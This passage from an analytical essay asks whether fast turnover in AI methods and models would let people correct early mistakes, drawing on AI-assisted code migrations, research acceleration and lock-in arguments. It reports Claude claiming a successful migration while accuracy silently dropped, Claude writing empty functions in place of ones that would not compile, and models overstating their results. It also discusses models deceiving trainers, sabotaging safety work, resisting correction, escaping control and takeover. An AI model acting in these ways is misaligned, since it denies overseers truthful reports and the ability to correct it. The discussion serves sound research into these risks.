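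In all three cases, users could leave one at a time without losing much. Leaving IPv4 or JavaScript would have required thousands of organisations to act, including some that no longer had anyone maintaining their software. This pattern fits the conditions for a QWERTY-style argument, but it comes from seven hand-picked cases. To estimate how often dominant technologies last, researchers would need to list every technology that was dominant in a given year, regardless of what happened to it later, and then follow them all.

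Any one of TCP/IP, x86, JavaScript and Windows is enough to prove that a technology can become entrenched in a fast-moving industry, though these older cases can't show how likely that is in AI.

### Replacement, extension and bypass

The challengers in these histories took three routes. A direct replacement is meant to take over the incumbent's job. A compatible extension adds to the incumbent and keeps existing software working. A bypass serves a new use or market where the incumbent's installed base gives it little advantage.

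| Incumbent | Challenger | Route | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | IPv6 | Replacement | Reaches about half of users, but most networks still need IPv4 |
| IPv4 | NAT | Extension | In use almost everywhere |
| x86 | Itanium | Replacement | Failed |
| x86 | AMD's 64-bit instructions | Extension | Became the standard |
| x86 | Arm in phones | Bypass | Dominant in phones |
| x86 | Arm in Macs | Replacement, with a converter | Complete |
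| JavaScript | Dart in browsers | Replacement | Failed |
| JavaScript | 2015 edition and WebAssembly | Extension | In wide use |
| Windows | OS/2 and Windows RT | Replacement | Failed |
| Windows | Android and iPhone | Bypass | Dominant in phones |
| Internet Explorer | Chrome | Replacement | Succeeded |
| Flash | Open web standards | Bypass on phones, then replacement | Succeeded |
| Symbian | Android and iPhone | Replacement | Succeeded |

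Extending an established technology can look like turnover while making that technology harder to replace. AMD's 64-bit extension of x86 seriously set back Intel's plans, but it kept x86 in use for another two decades in the computers where Itanium was supposed to replace it. NAT likewise made the move to IPv6 much less urgent.

A technology that bypasses an incumbent can eventually replace it. Akhshabi and Dovrolis note that in the 1970s and 1980s TCP/IP mostly carried email and file transfers, which telephone networks didn't offer, so the two hardly competed. Decades later, TCP/IP was taking over telephone calls as well. Arm chips were similarly used in phones for years before Apple put them in the Mac.

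Until that happens, people who depend on the old technology remain exposed to its faults. In July 2024, seven years after Android overtook Windows in web use, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

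## Whether AI makes its own foundations cheaper to replace

Windows and x86 lasted partly because leaving them meant rewriting or translating so much software. AI agents can now do a lot of that work, which should weaken lock-in. AI could also weaken it by helping researchers find better methods sooner. But models learn from existing code, so they may steer people towards tools that are already popular.

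### Rewriting large programs

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and mistakes kept causing crashes. In May 2026 he moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days.

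Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files, then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. Two copies reviewed each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Claude then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and, after that, the failing tests. Sumner mostly read the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong, for instance when Claude began writing empty functions in place of ones that wouldn't compile.

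The port cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do it by hand, with no time to improve anything else, so he would never have tried. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, Claude cut the cost from $600,000 to about $170,000. A company that gained $100,000 a year from the new language would recover its costs in less than two years instead of six.

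Bun's existing tests made over a million checks and worked with both the Zig and Rust versions because they were written in a third language. The Rust version passed them all but still had 19 new faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently.

GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its programming assistant, Copilot. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that agents produced over 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. The work took about $120,000 and three weeks of the lead engineer's time. He replaced one component at a time, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration. Teammates reviewed the work and connected it to other software, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), which corrects the popular story that one engineer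 did it alone. But no human read all of the new code.

These success stories come from companies that sell coding agents, including Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs Sumner. A company whose rewrite failed would be less likely to publish an account of it. Bun's port was also a deliberately literal translation that changed the language but kept the old design.

Even so, AI has made code easier to write, and this is already changing which tools companies are willing to give up. Shopify used React Native, which lets programmers write most of an app once for both iPhones and Android phones. According to Engineer's Codex, Shopify is now replacing it with a separate app for each system, because the better performance is worth the work of maintaining two.

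### Moving programs off Nvidia's chips

CUDA is a harder test, because the new code has to suit a different chip. In *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) used Claude to move ten small research projects from Nvidia's graphics chips to Google's TPUs. Eight of the ten kept the behaviour that mattered to the project. The median project took under two hours and $10 of Claude usage, and people had to step in 2.4 times on average. Only three projects ran both faster and more cheaply on the TPU than on the Nvidia chip.

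Of Claude's 70 runs, 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. Some of those 26 only ran very slowly, but others changed the calculation.

The most worrying failure came in a further test, when Claude moved one project to a machine with four TPU chips. The program finished normally and Claude reported success, but the trained model's accuracy was 84.89 per cent instead of 86.53. This was lower than the published score of the older method the project was meant to improve on.

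The probable cause was a change in the order of two operations. The original program averaged the gradients from all the chips and then limited the size of the result, while the migrated one applied the limit on each chip before averaging. The limit keeps any single training step from changing the model too much. Suppose four chips calculate gradients of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the limit is 1. Averaging first gives 1, which is within the limit. Applying the limit first turns the 4 into a 1, so the average is only 0.25.

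Good tests might have caught this, but only seven of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues collected had any tests written by their authors. The ten they migrated were among those they expected to be easiest, so larger projects may well go worse. But better tools help. With TorchTPU, a version of the same project needed 28 lines of new executable code, trained 1.86 times as fast as on the Nvidia chip, and cost 25 per cent less.

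AI companies report bigger savings on their own systems:

- Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that work on AMD's chips that used to take up to 12 months took about three days. This covers only one model, and only the stage in which it processes a prompt. The claim comes from a slide that Anthropic showed to investors before selling its shares, according to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026).
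- *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes agents that write kernels at Meta. They produced correct versions of 160 PyTorch operations for each of three kinds of chip, 480 in all, and cut development from weeks to hours. One of the chips is Meta's own, which was missing from the models' training data, so Meta gave the agents written information about it.

Translation in a single pass is less reliable. *Kaizen* (2026) cites models specially trained to translate CUDA into OpenMP, a standard that works on chips from several makers. The best model was correct 79 per cent of the time. If each of a program's ten parts had an independent 79 per cent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 9 per cent of the time. Agents that can run the code and try again should do much better, provided the tests are good.

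Nvidia told Business Insider that it, too, uses agents to develop CUDA faster, 凤凰网 reports. Rivals may therefore never match everything CUDA offers, but a customer who needs only a few kernels can still switch away from it more cheaply than before.

### Costs that remain when code is cheap

*Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare* (Bingmann, 2026) argues that AI has made new code easy to write, while existing code remains hard to change because its parts depend on each other. If a programmer changes the inputs a function requires, all the code that uses the function has to change too. The Bun port two months later suggests that agents can make these changes when one team controls all the code, but they can't do so in software that belongs to other people.

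*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise millions of lines of code in months. It responds to a Microsoft job advertisement whose goal was a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner's port was faster than that, but the post is mainly about old systems in places like banks and governments, where the tests may be much worse. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, adds that an old system's code no longer fully describes how the system behaves. Some of what an engineer needs to know is in colleagues' heads or in what other teams have come to expect.

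Four kinds of cost would remain even if agents wrote perfect code for free:

- Data. An agent can convert files from one format to another, but it can't recover records that a supplier won't hand over.
- Certification. Software in an aircraft or a medical device needs a regulator's approval, and a rewritten version may need new evidence even if it does exactly the same thing.
- Staff habits. An agent can't shorten the 100 hours a typist needs to learn Dvorak. Programmers may find changes easier now that they write less code themselves, and Sumner says his team finds the new Bun code very similar to the old.
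- Coordination. An agent might help a company add IPv6 to its network in a day, but the company would still need IPv4 until everyone else had moved.

Suppose leaving a technology costs $1 million, of which $600,000 is for rewriting code. If AI agents cut that part by 90 per cent, the total falls to $460,000. Even if rewriting the code were free, the total would still be $400,000. For IPv4 or the QWERTY keyboard, code is a much smaller share of the cost of switching, so AI may make little difference.

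Rewriting software with AI can also create a new dependence on AI. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* argues that control over the systems that produce software becomes more important as AI does more of the work. A company with 800,000 lines of code that nobody has read in full will probably need AI to maintain them. But this need not tie the company to one supplier, because a rival's agent can read the same code.

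### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. It had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

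Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in between, but the October finding rests on published measurements, while the later remark came in an interview.

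Neither company's figures show whether AI is finding new approaches. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast through better data, better-tuned training and quicker experiments, with the same architecture and training methods. That would leave the field just as committed to its current methods.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

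This was one task, and models have improved since. AI has also produced major results in mathematics, so it can find new ideas where it can check them. Training methods are harder to check because a good one may show its advantage only in a very large run. Agents can reduce the cost of writing the code for such a run, but not the cost of the computation.

### How AI could deepen existing choices

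A model learns most about the languages and libraries most common in its training data. If it then recommends them, people write more code with them, and later models learn from that code. This is the same kind of feedback as in Arthur's model.

Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, tested eight models for such preferences. When a problem could be solved in any language, the models chose Python in 90 to 97 per cent of cases. When asked to start projects for which speed mattered and Python was a poor fit, they still used it 58 per cent of the time and never used Rust. In 83 per cent of the project tasks, they used a different language from the ones they had recommended when asked. They also favoured well-known libraries, which makes it harder for newer ones to attract users.

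These models are now old, and their choices were only defaults. Sumner and GitHub both asked for Rust and got it. Defaults therefore matter most when the user has no preference, as when someone who can't program asks for an app. They matter less for an experienced team that can give a model good documentation, as Meta did for its own chip.

A second effect could hold back new methods even if models had no such preference. Suppose an agent makes work on transformers five times as fast but work on an unfamiliar architecture only twice as fast. Without the agent, a team that spends a month on the new architecture gives up a month's progress on transformers. With it, the team makes two months' worth of progress on the new architecture but gives up five on transformers, or 2.5 months for each month gained. If the agent speeds up both equally, the trade-off stays the same as before, and the team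 has time to explore more.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these is closer to the truth. Agents probably help more with familiar designs, because they have more examples to learn from. But they may reduce the disadvantage new designs face on existing chips. Making linear attention fast on Huawei's chip took about 13,000 lines of new code, the kind of work Meta's agents now do in hours.

Companies may also make their software more uniform so that agents can work on it. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) describes an agent that updates code across thousands of Spotify's projects. The agent produced changes faster than people could approve them, and the company pushed to standardise the projects. With standardised projects, the next company-wide change takes less work, but fewer teams try something different.

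Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science as a whole to gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps and can stop where no small step helps, even if a very different solution would be better. Students learn the existing methods, and reviewers and funders prefer work that extends them. He warns that AI could amplify this lock-in, though he also thinks it could help scientists explore alternatives. The comparison can't show that today's AI methods have reached such a point, because nobody knows what the best alternative would be. But an agent rewarded for improving a benchmark score will usually find it easier to adjust a working transformer than to start again with a design that scores worse at first.

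## Whether today's turnover predicts turnover near transformative AI

The worry about lock-in is mostly about a later period, when AI becomes transformative, meaning that its effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The evidence on turnover comes from before that point. To use it as reassurance, someone has to argue roughly as follows:

1. Methods, models and suppliers in AI have changed quickly.
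2. The changes have reached the parts of AI where a dangerous mistake would lie.
3. Whatever caused the changes will still be at work when AI becomes transformative.
4. Replacing a technology also gets rid of its mistakes.

If all four statements are true, people will still be able to correct early mistakes. The short version of the argument, that AI changes too fast for anything to become locked in, includes only the first statement.

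Models and market shares have changed quickly. It is much less clear whether the parts of AI development that could contain a dangerous mistake have changed too, partly because nobody knows which parts those are. The next release might fix a mistake confined to one model. But if models learn to deceive their trainers because of how reinforcement learning rewards them, a customer who switched companies would get a different model with the same fault. The fault could also come from an older method, such as gradient descent or pretraining on human text.

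### Google DeepMind's assumption

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that does at least as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their plan is based on the assumption that the "current paradigm" will remain the dominant way to build more capable AI for the foreseeable future.

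DeepMind defines the paradigm broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and looking for algorithms that do so more efficiently. Replacing recurrent networks with transformers and adding reasoning training were both progress within this paradigm. Methods could therefore keep changing every few years without contradicting DeepMind's assumption.

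Half of their case is that the current approach will not hit a wall before about 2030. The computation in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and a study they rely on found that electricity, chips and data could support a run in 2030 with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's. The other half concerns the difficulties facing any rival:

- Expertise and investment. Companies have built data centres for the current approach, and engineers have trained for it. Nvidia grew about thirtyfold in five years, and AI courses on the teaching site Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in 2023. A new approach could not use all this equipment and skill as efficiently.
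- Incentives. While the current approach keeps improving, research on an alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off. Success could also make a company's existing equipment less valuable.
- The lack of a mature rival. Shah and colleagues knew of no alternative that came close to competing.

The advantages in expertise, investment and incentives are sources of lock-in and would work against even a better rival. Even the lack of a mature rival is weak evidence that the dominant technology is inherently better. In Arthur's model, a technology that nobody adopts never becomes good, so we would expect to see no strong rivals whether or not the dominant one had more potential.

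The cost of training a frontier model grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the more expensive training becomes, the more a company would gain from a cheaper alternative, but they still expect the current approach to attract the vast majority of research investment.

They also admit that if a different paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach from the beginning. This makes turnover less reassuring. A change of paradigm might remove a dangerous flaw, but it could also remove the tools people had developed for finding flaws. For instance, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would be useless if the next kind of AI didn't write any.

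A safety plan can also go out of date while the paradigm stays the same. Shah and colleagues postponed work on goal drift, in which an AI's goals change as it learns new concepts during use, partly because AI still seemed poor at this kind of learning. They pointed to ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In November 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent on the second version. That is a reason to return to the problem sooner, though it doesn't show that models' goals drift.

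### Researchers who expect a different approach

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, thinks large language models are a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his reasons. LeCun wants to develop world models, which learn how the physical world behaves and predict how actions will change it. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that the next breakthrough would come from such systems. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, where he thinks sequences are easier to predict.

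LeCun and DeepMind could both be right, because a world model might still be a neural network that learns from vast amounts of data. Shah and colleagues' examples of a real break with the paradigm are much stranger: systems that hardly learn at all, and computer emulations of human brains. If world models prevailed, developers would probably give up next-token prediction as the main pretraining task. That would be a bigger change than any since the transformer, but developers might keep most of the rest of the current paradigm.

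LeCun has found backers for his idea. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported in June that he was raising $1 billion. This is a lot for a new company, but Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight days in the second quarter of 2026. So far, this fits DeepMind's expectation that alternatives will get some funding and the current approach far more.

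Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, worries about a more radical change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he says he thinks the human cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm, which has let people invent farming, science and rockets with almost no further evolution. He concludes that an algorithm this powerful exists, though nobody has worked out what it is. He notes that LSTMs and transformers improve with computation at different rates, and he expects an unfamiliar algorithm to scale differently from both.

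Byrnes guesses that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Once the new approach showed any impressive results, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to far outperform people at essentially everything. He thinks tens of thousands of groups could then build such a system. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) says his view of the main threat has not changed.

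In Byrnes's scenario, the established methods and the companies that own the big data centres would very suddenly lose their lead. This would be the fastest turnover in the history of AI. He expects it to be a disaster, because the new systems would be much harder to align (to give the goals their makers intended) and nobody would have time to learn how. LeCun also expects a new approach, but he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). We could therefore know that current methods will be replaced without knowing whether the change would be good or bad.

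The brain is good evidence that some very capable learning algorithm exists. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple enough for a small group to find, and weaker still that the first working version would be strong. For example, the transformer's early lead over a well-tuned LSTM was small, and became overwhelming only after years and much larger budgets.

Critics also ask why, if a far better approach exists, nobody has found it. Byrnes replied in 2025 that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite its fame and a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled that problem in November 2026. This helps his argument in one way, because it shows that a problem can go unsolved for over a century and still have a solution. But he also expected language models to be just another tool in the search for a new approach, like a programming library. The proof makes that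 expectation look less safe. If AI does much of the searching, the companies with the best current models may well find the new approach first.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is a reply to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new approach. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for how long to wait when there is little else to go on. If t years have passed since the last major advance, the chance of waiting at least T more years for the next is

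t / (t + T)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that something as important arrives within the next three years is 3/(9 + 3) = 25 per cent. Counting from modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, gives a 25 per cent chance of a comparable advance within about five years.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a major advance. Someone who started from reasoning training in 2024 would get a 25 per cent chance within eight months. According to the post's other argument, which is more useful, leading companies will avoid risky alternatives for as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If that stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing ideas, then use their chips on whichever worked. On this view, the method would change but the same few companies would stay in front.

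### What could change the pace of turnover

Rivals have been able to catch up because they could buy enough chips, learn roughly what the leader had done and use the leader's own models. All of this could change. Five companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, so if transformative AI needs enormous training runs, few others will be able to replace whoever builds it first. (If Byrnes is right about gaming chips, this concentration will hardly matter.)

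A company could also keep its best model for its own research, where rivals couldn't distil it. Sales figures wouldn't show that its lead was widening, and customers might keep switching between the weaker models on sale as freely as before.

As the figures on task length showed, a constant lag means a bigger gap when progress is faster, and unreleased models would widen it further. Suppose the leader's models improve by 2 points a month on a capability index and a follower is four months behind. The follower is then 8 points behind, which is about the average gap Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026. If AI speeds up research at both companies until they improve by 6 points a month, and the follower stays four months behind, the gap grows to 24 points.

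| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly improvement | 2 points | 6 points |
| Follower's lag | 4 months | 4 months |
| Gap with the leader's released model | 8 points | 24 points |
| Gap if the leader's best model is also 2 months from release | 12 points | 36 points |
| Lag that would keep the first gap at 8 points | 4 months | 40 days |

Cutting the lag to 40 days would be very hard, since a training run alone can take longer than that.

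A lead can compound like this without the lag getting longer. If the speed of research at each company depends only on how good its own models are, a follower four months behind will speed up just as the leader did, four months later. The lag stays at four months while the difference in ability keeps growing. So if the published lags stay steady over the next year, that will not be evidence against a compounding lead. The lag would grow only if the leader had some further advantage, such as more chips, or if the follower lost access to the leader's models.

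People still disagree about how much research will speed up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If the chasm persists, AI could speed up the tuning of existing methods much more than the search for new ones.

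### How advanced AI could preserve a choice

So far, lock-in has meant that people find a technology too expensive or difficult to leave. Advanced AI could also deliberately keep a decision in force. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

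Their reasoning starts from the ways in which institutions usually change. Rulers die, and their successors want something else. Written rules become ambiguous as circumstances change. Officials disobey, or an enemy conquers the state. AGI could deal with each of these:

- An institution could store its goals digitally, in many copies, and repair any copy that became corrupted.
- It could store AI systems that understood what the founders meant, and consult them whenever a new situation made the rules unclear.
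- AI systems could do the work of officials, soldiers and police. They would not age, and the institution could reset any whose goals had begun to drift.
- If no rival were strong enough to threaten it, the institution could prevent rebellions and spread its copies widely enough to survive natural disasters.

The first of these relies on ordinary error correction. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a record, and a given digit in each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks. At each check, the institution restores the digit that appears in most copies. With three copies, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. The chance of a wrong majority is about one in 100,000 with five copies and about one in 80 million with nine. Extra copies are cheap, so the record could last almost indefinitely.

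But error correction preserves whatever the institution stored at the start. If the founders made a mistake in the original goals, every copy will contain it, and the system will undo later attempts to fix it as if they were damage. The institution could keep replacing its chips and models without changing those goals, much as railways have replaced all of Stephenson's equipment but kept his track gauge.

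In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in would be possible. Somebody would need overwhelming power, a wish to fix the future in place, and AI that reliably did what they wanted. Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed this claim as one of the weakest parts of his case, called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it up. *AGI and Lock-In* goes into far more detail, but its argument is still about technology that does not exist.

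Goals might also persist without anybody planning it. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do most of the work of making later AI safe. An early system with the right goals would try to pass them on, but one with the wrong goals could sabotage the work, and people might have trouble noticing because new research is hard to check. A model might also try to keep training from changing its goals. In 2026, Apollo Research and Anthropic both reported occasional cases of models reasoning about how their behaviour in training would affect what they or their successors became, but these models were far from consistently trying to resist correction.

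### Surviving the first failure

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this will not work for superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower everyone, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If they fail then, people will not get another chance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test extensively on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

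If they are right, it makes no difference how quickly companies were replacing their models beforehand, because a new release every four months gives people a chance to correct the last model only if they can still make the next one.

One reply is that developers will have plenty of warning. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity," meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as computation and research effort increase gradually. Developers could then test their methods at each level of capability and find faults while they are still small. But the assumption does not limit how fast capabilities advance in calendar time. If AI accelerated research enough, capabilities could advance several levels in a month, and Shah and colleagues expect that people would need AI's help to notice and fix problems in time.

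Continuous progress makes the first dangerous failure less likely to be a complete surprise, but some system would still be the first capable of overpowering people, however small the improvement over the one before. The disagreement is about whether failures in weaker systems are similar enough for developers to learn what they need from them. Studying a model that behaves badly because it is confused might not help developers much with a model that behaves well because it knows it is being watched.

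Other people doubt that any single system will be in a position to take over. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being autonomous agents. In November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative but argued that people and organisations will adapt to it more slowly than its capabilities improve, and that this will set the pace of its effects. AI might discover a new drug quickly, they note, but the drug would still have to go through years of clinical trials. They expect very capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to depend less on every model being aligned. They also want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central.

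This is a strong reply to scenarios in which AI does harm through products that hospitals, banks and governments adopt over many years, because those institutions would have time to see problems and stop. It is weaker against the scenario Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because a system could escape control inside the company that built it, before any customer had adopted it. Resilience would still help there if, for example, the computers a rogue system tried to break into were well defended. It would help less if one company's unreleased model were far more capable than anything the defenders could use.

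Slow change is not always reversible either. Jedlička discusses scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes over more and more economic and political work until institutions no longer serve human interests and people have lost the means to change them. No single step is a disaster, and there is no obvious moment to stop. He thinks people would resist more than they do in these scenarios, and that the resulting conflict could slow or redirect the process. He may be right, but people would have much less power to resist after losing their economic importance than they have now.

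### Replacement and reversal

People can replace a technology often and still be unable to reverse a particular mistake. The last statement in the argument from turnover is that replacing a technology gets rid of its mistakes, and it is the easiest to miss because it is often true. For example, when a company withdraws a model with an irritating manner, the manner usually goes too.

| | The mistake is easy to reverse | The mistake is hard to reverse |
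|---|---|---|
| People replace the technology often | A chatbot flatters its users, and the next version doesn't | A company publishes the weights of a model that can help make weapons, and copies remain after better models replace it |
| People replace the technology rarely | Windows has a security hole, and Microsoft sends out a patch | IPv4 has too few addresses, and every network still has to support it |

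The Windows case should be some comfort to people who worry about entrenched methods, because reversing a mistake does not always require replacing the method. Developers might keep the transformer for another 20 years and still fix many of its faults with further training or outside controls. But somebody has to notice the mistake, and have the power and a reason to fix it, before the harm becomes permanent.

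Whether turnover removes faults from AI models depends largely on whether each new model inherits the faults of the last. It could inherit them through shared training data, through distillation, or because the old model helped design it. Suppose a new model takes over every four months, making nine replacements in three years, and each has a 95 per cent chance of inheriting a certain hidden fault. The chance that the fault lasts all three years is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. Replacing models twice as often would lower this only to 0.95¹⁸, or 40 per cent. Keeping the original pace but cutting the chance of inheritance to 50 per cent would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Market shares and release dates can be used to count replacements, but not to estimate the chance of inheritance.
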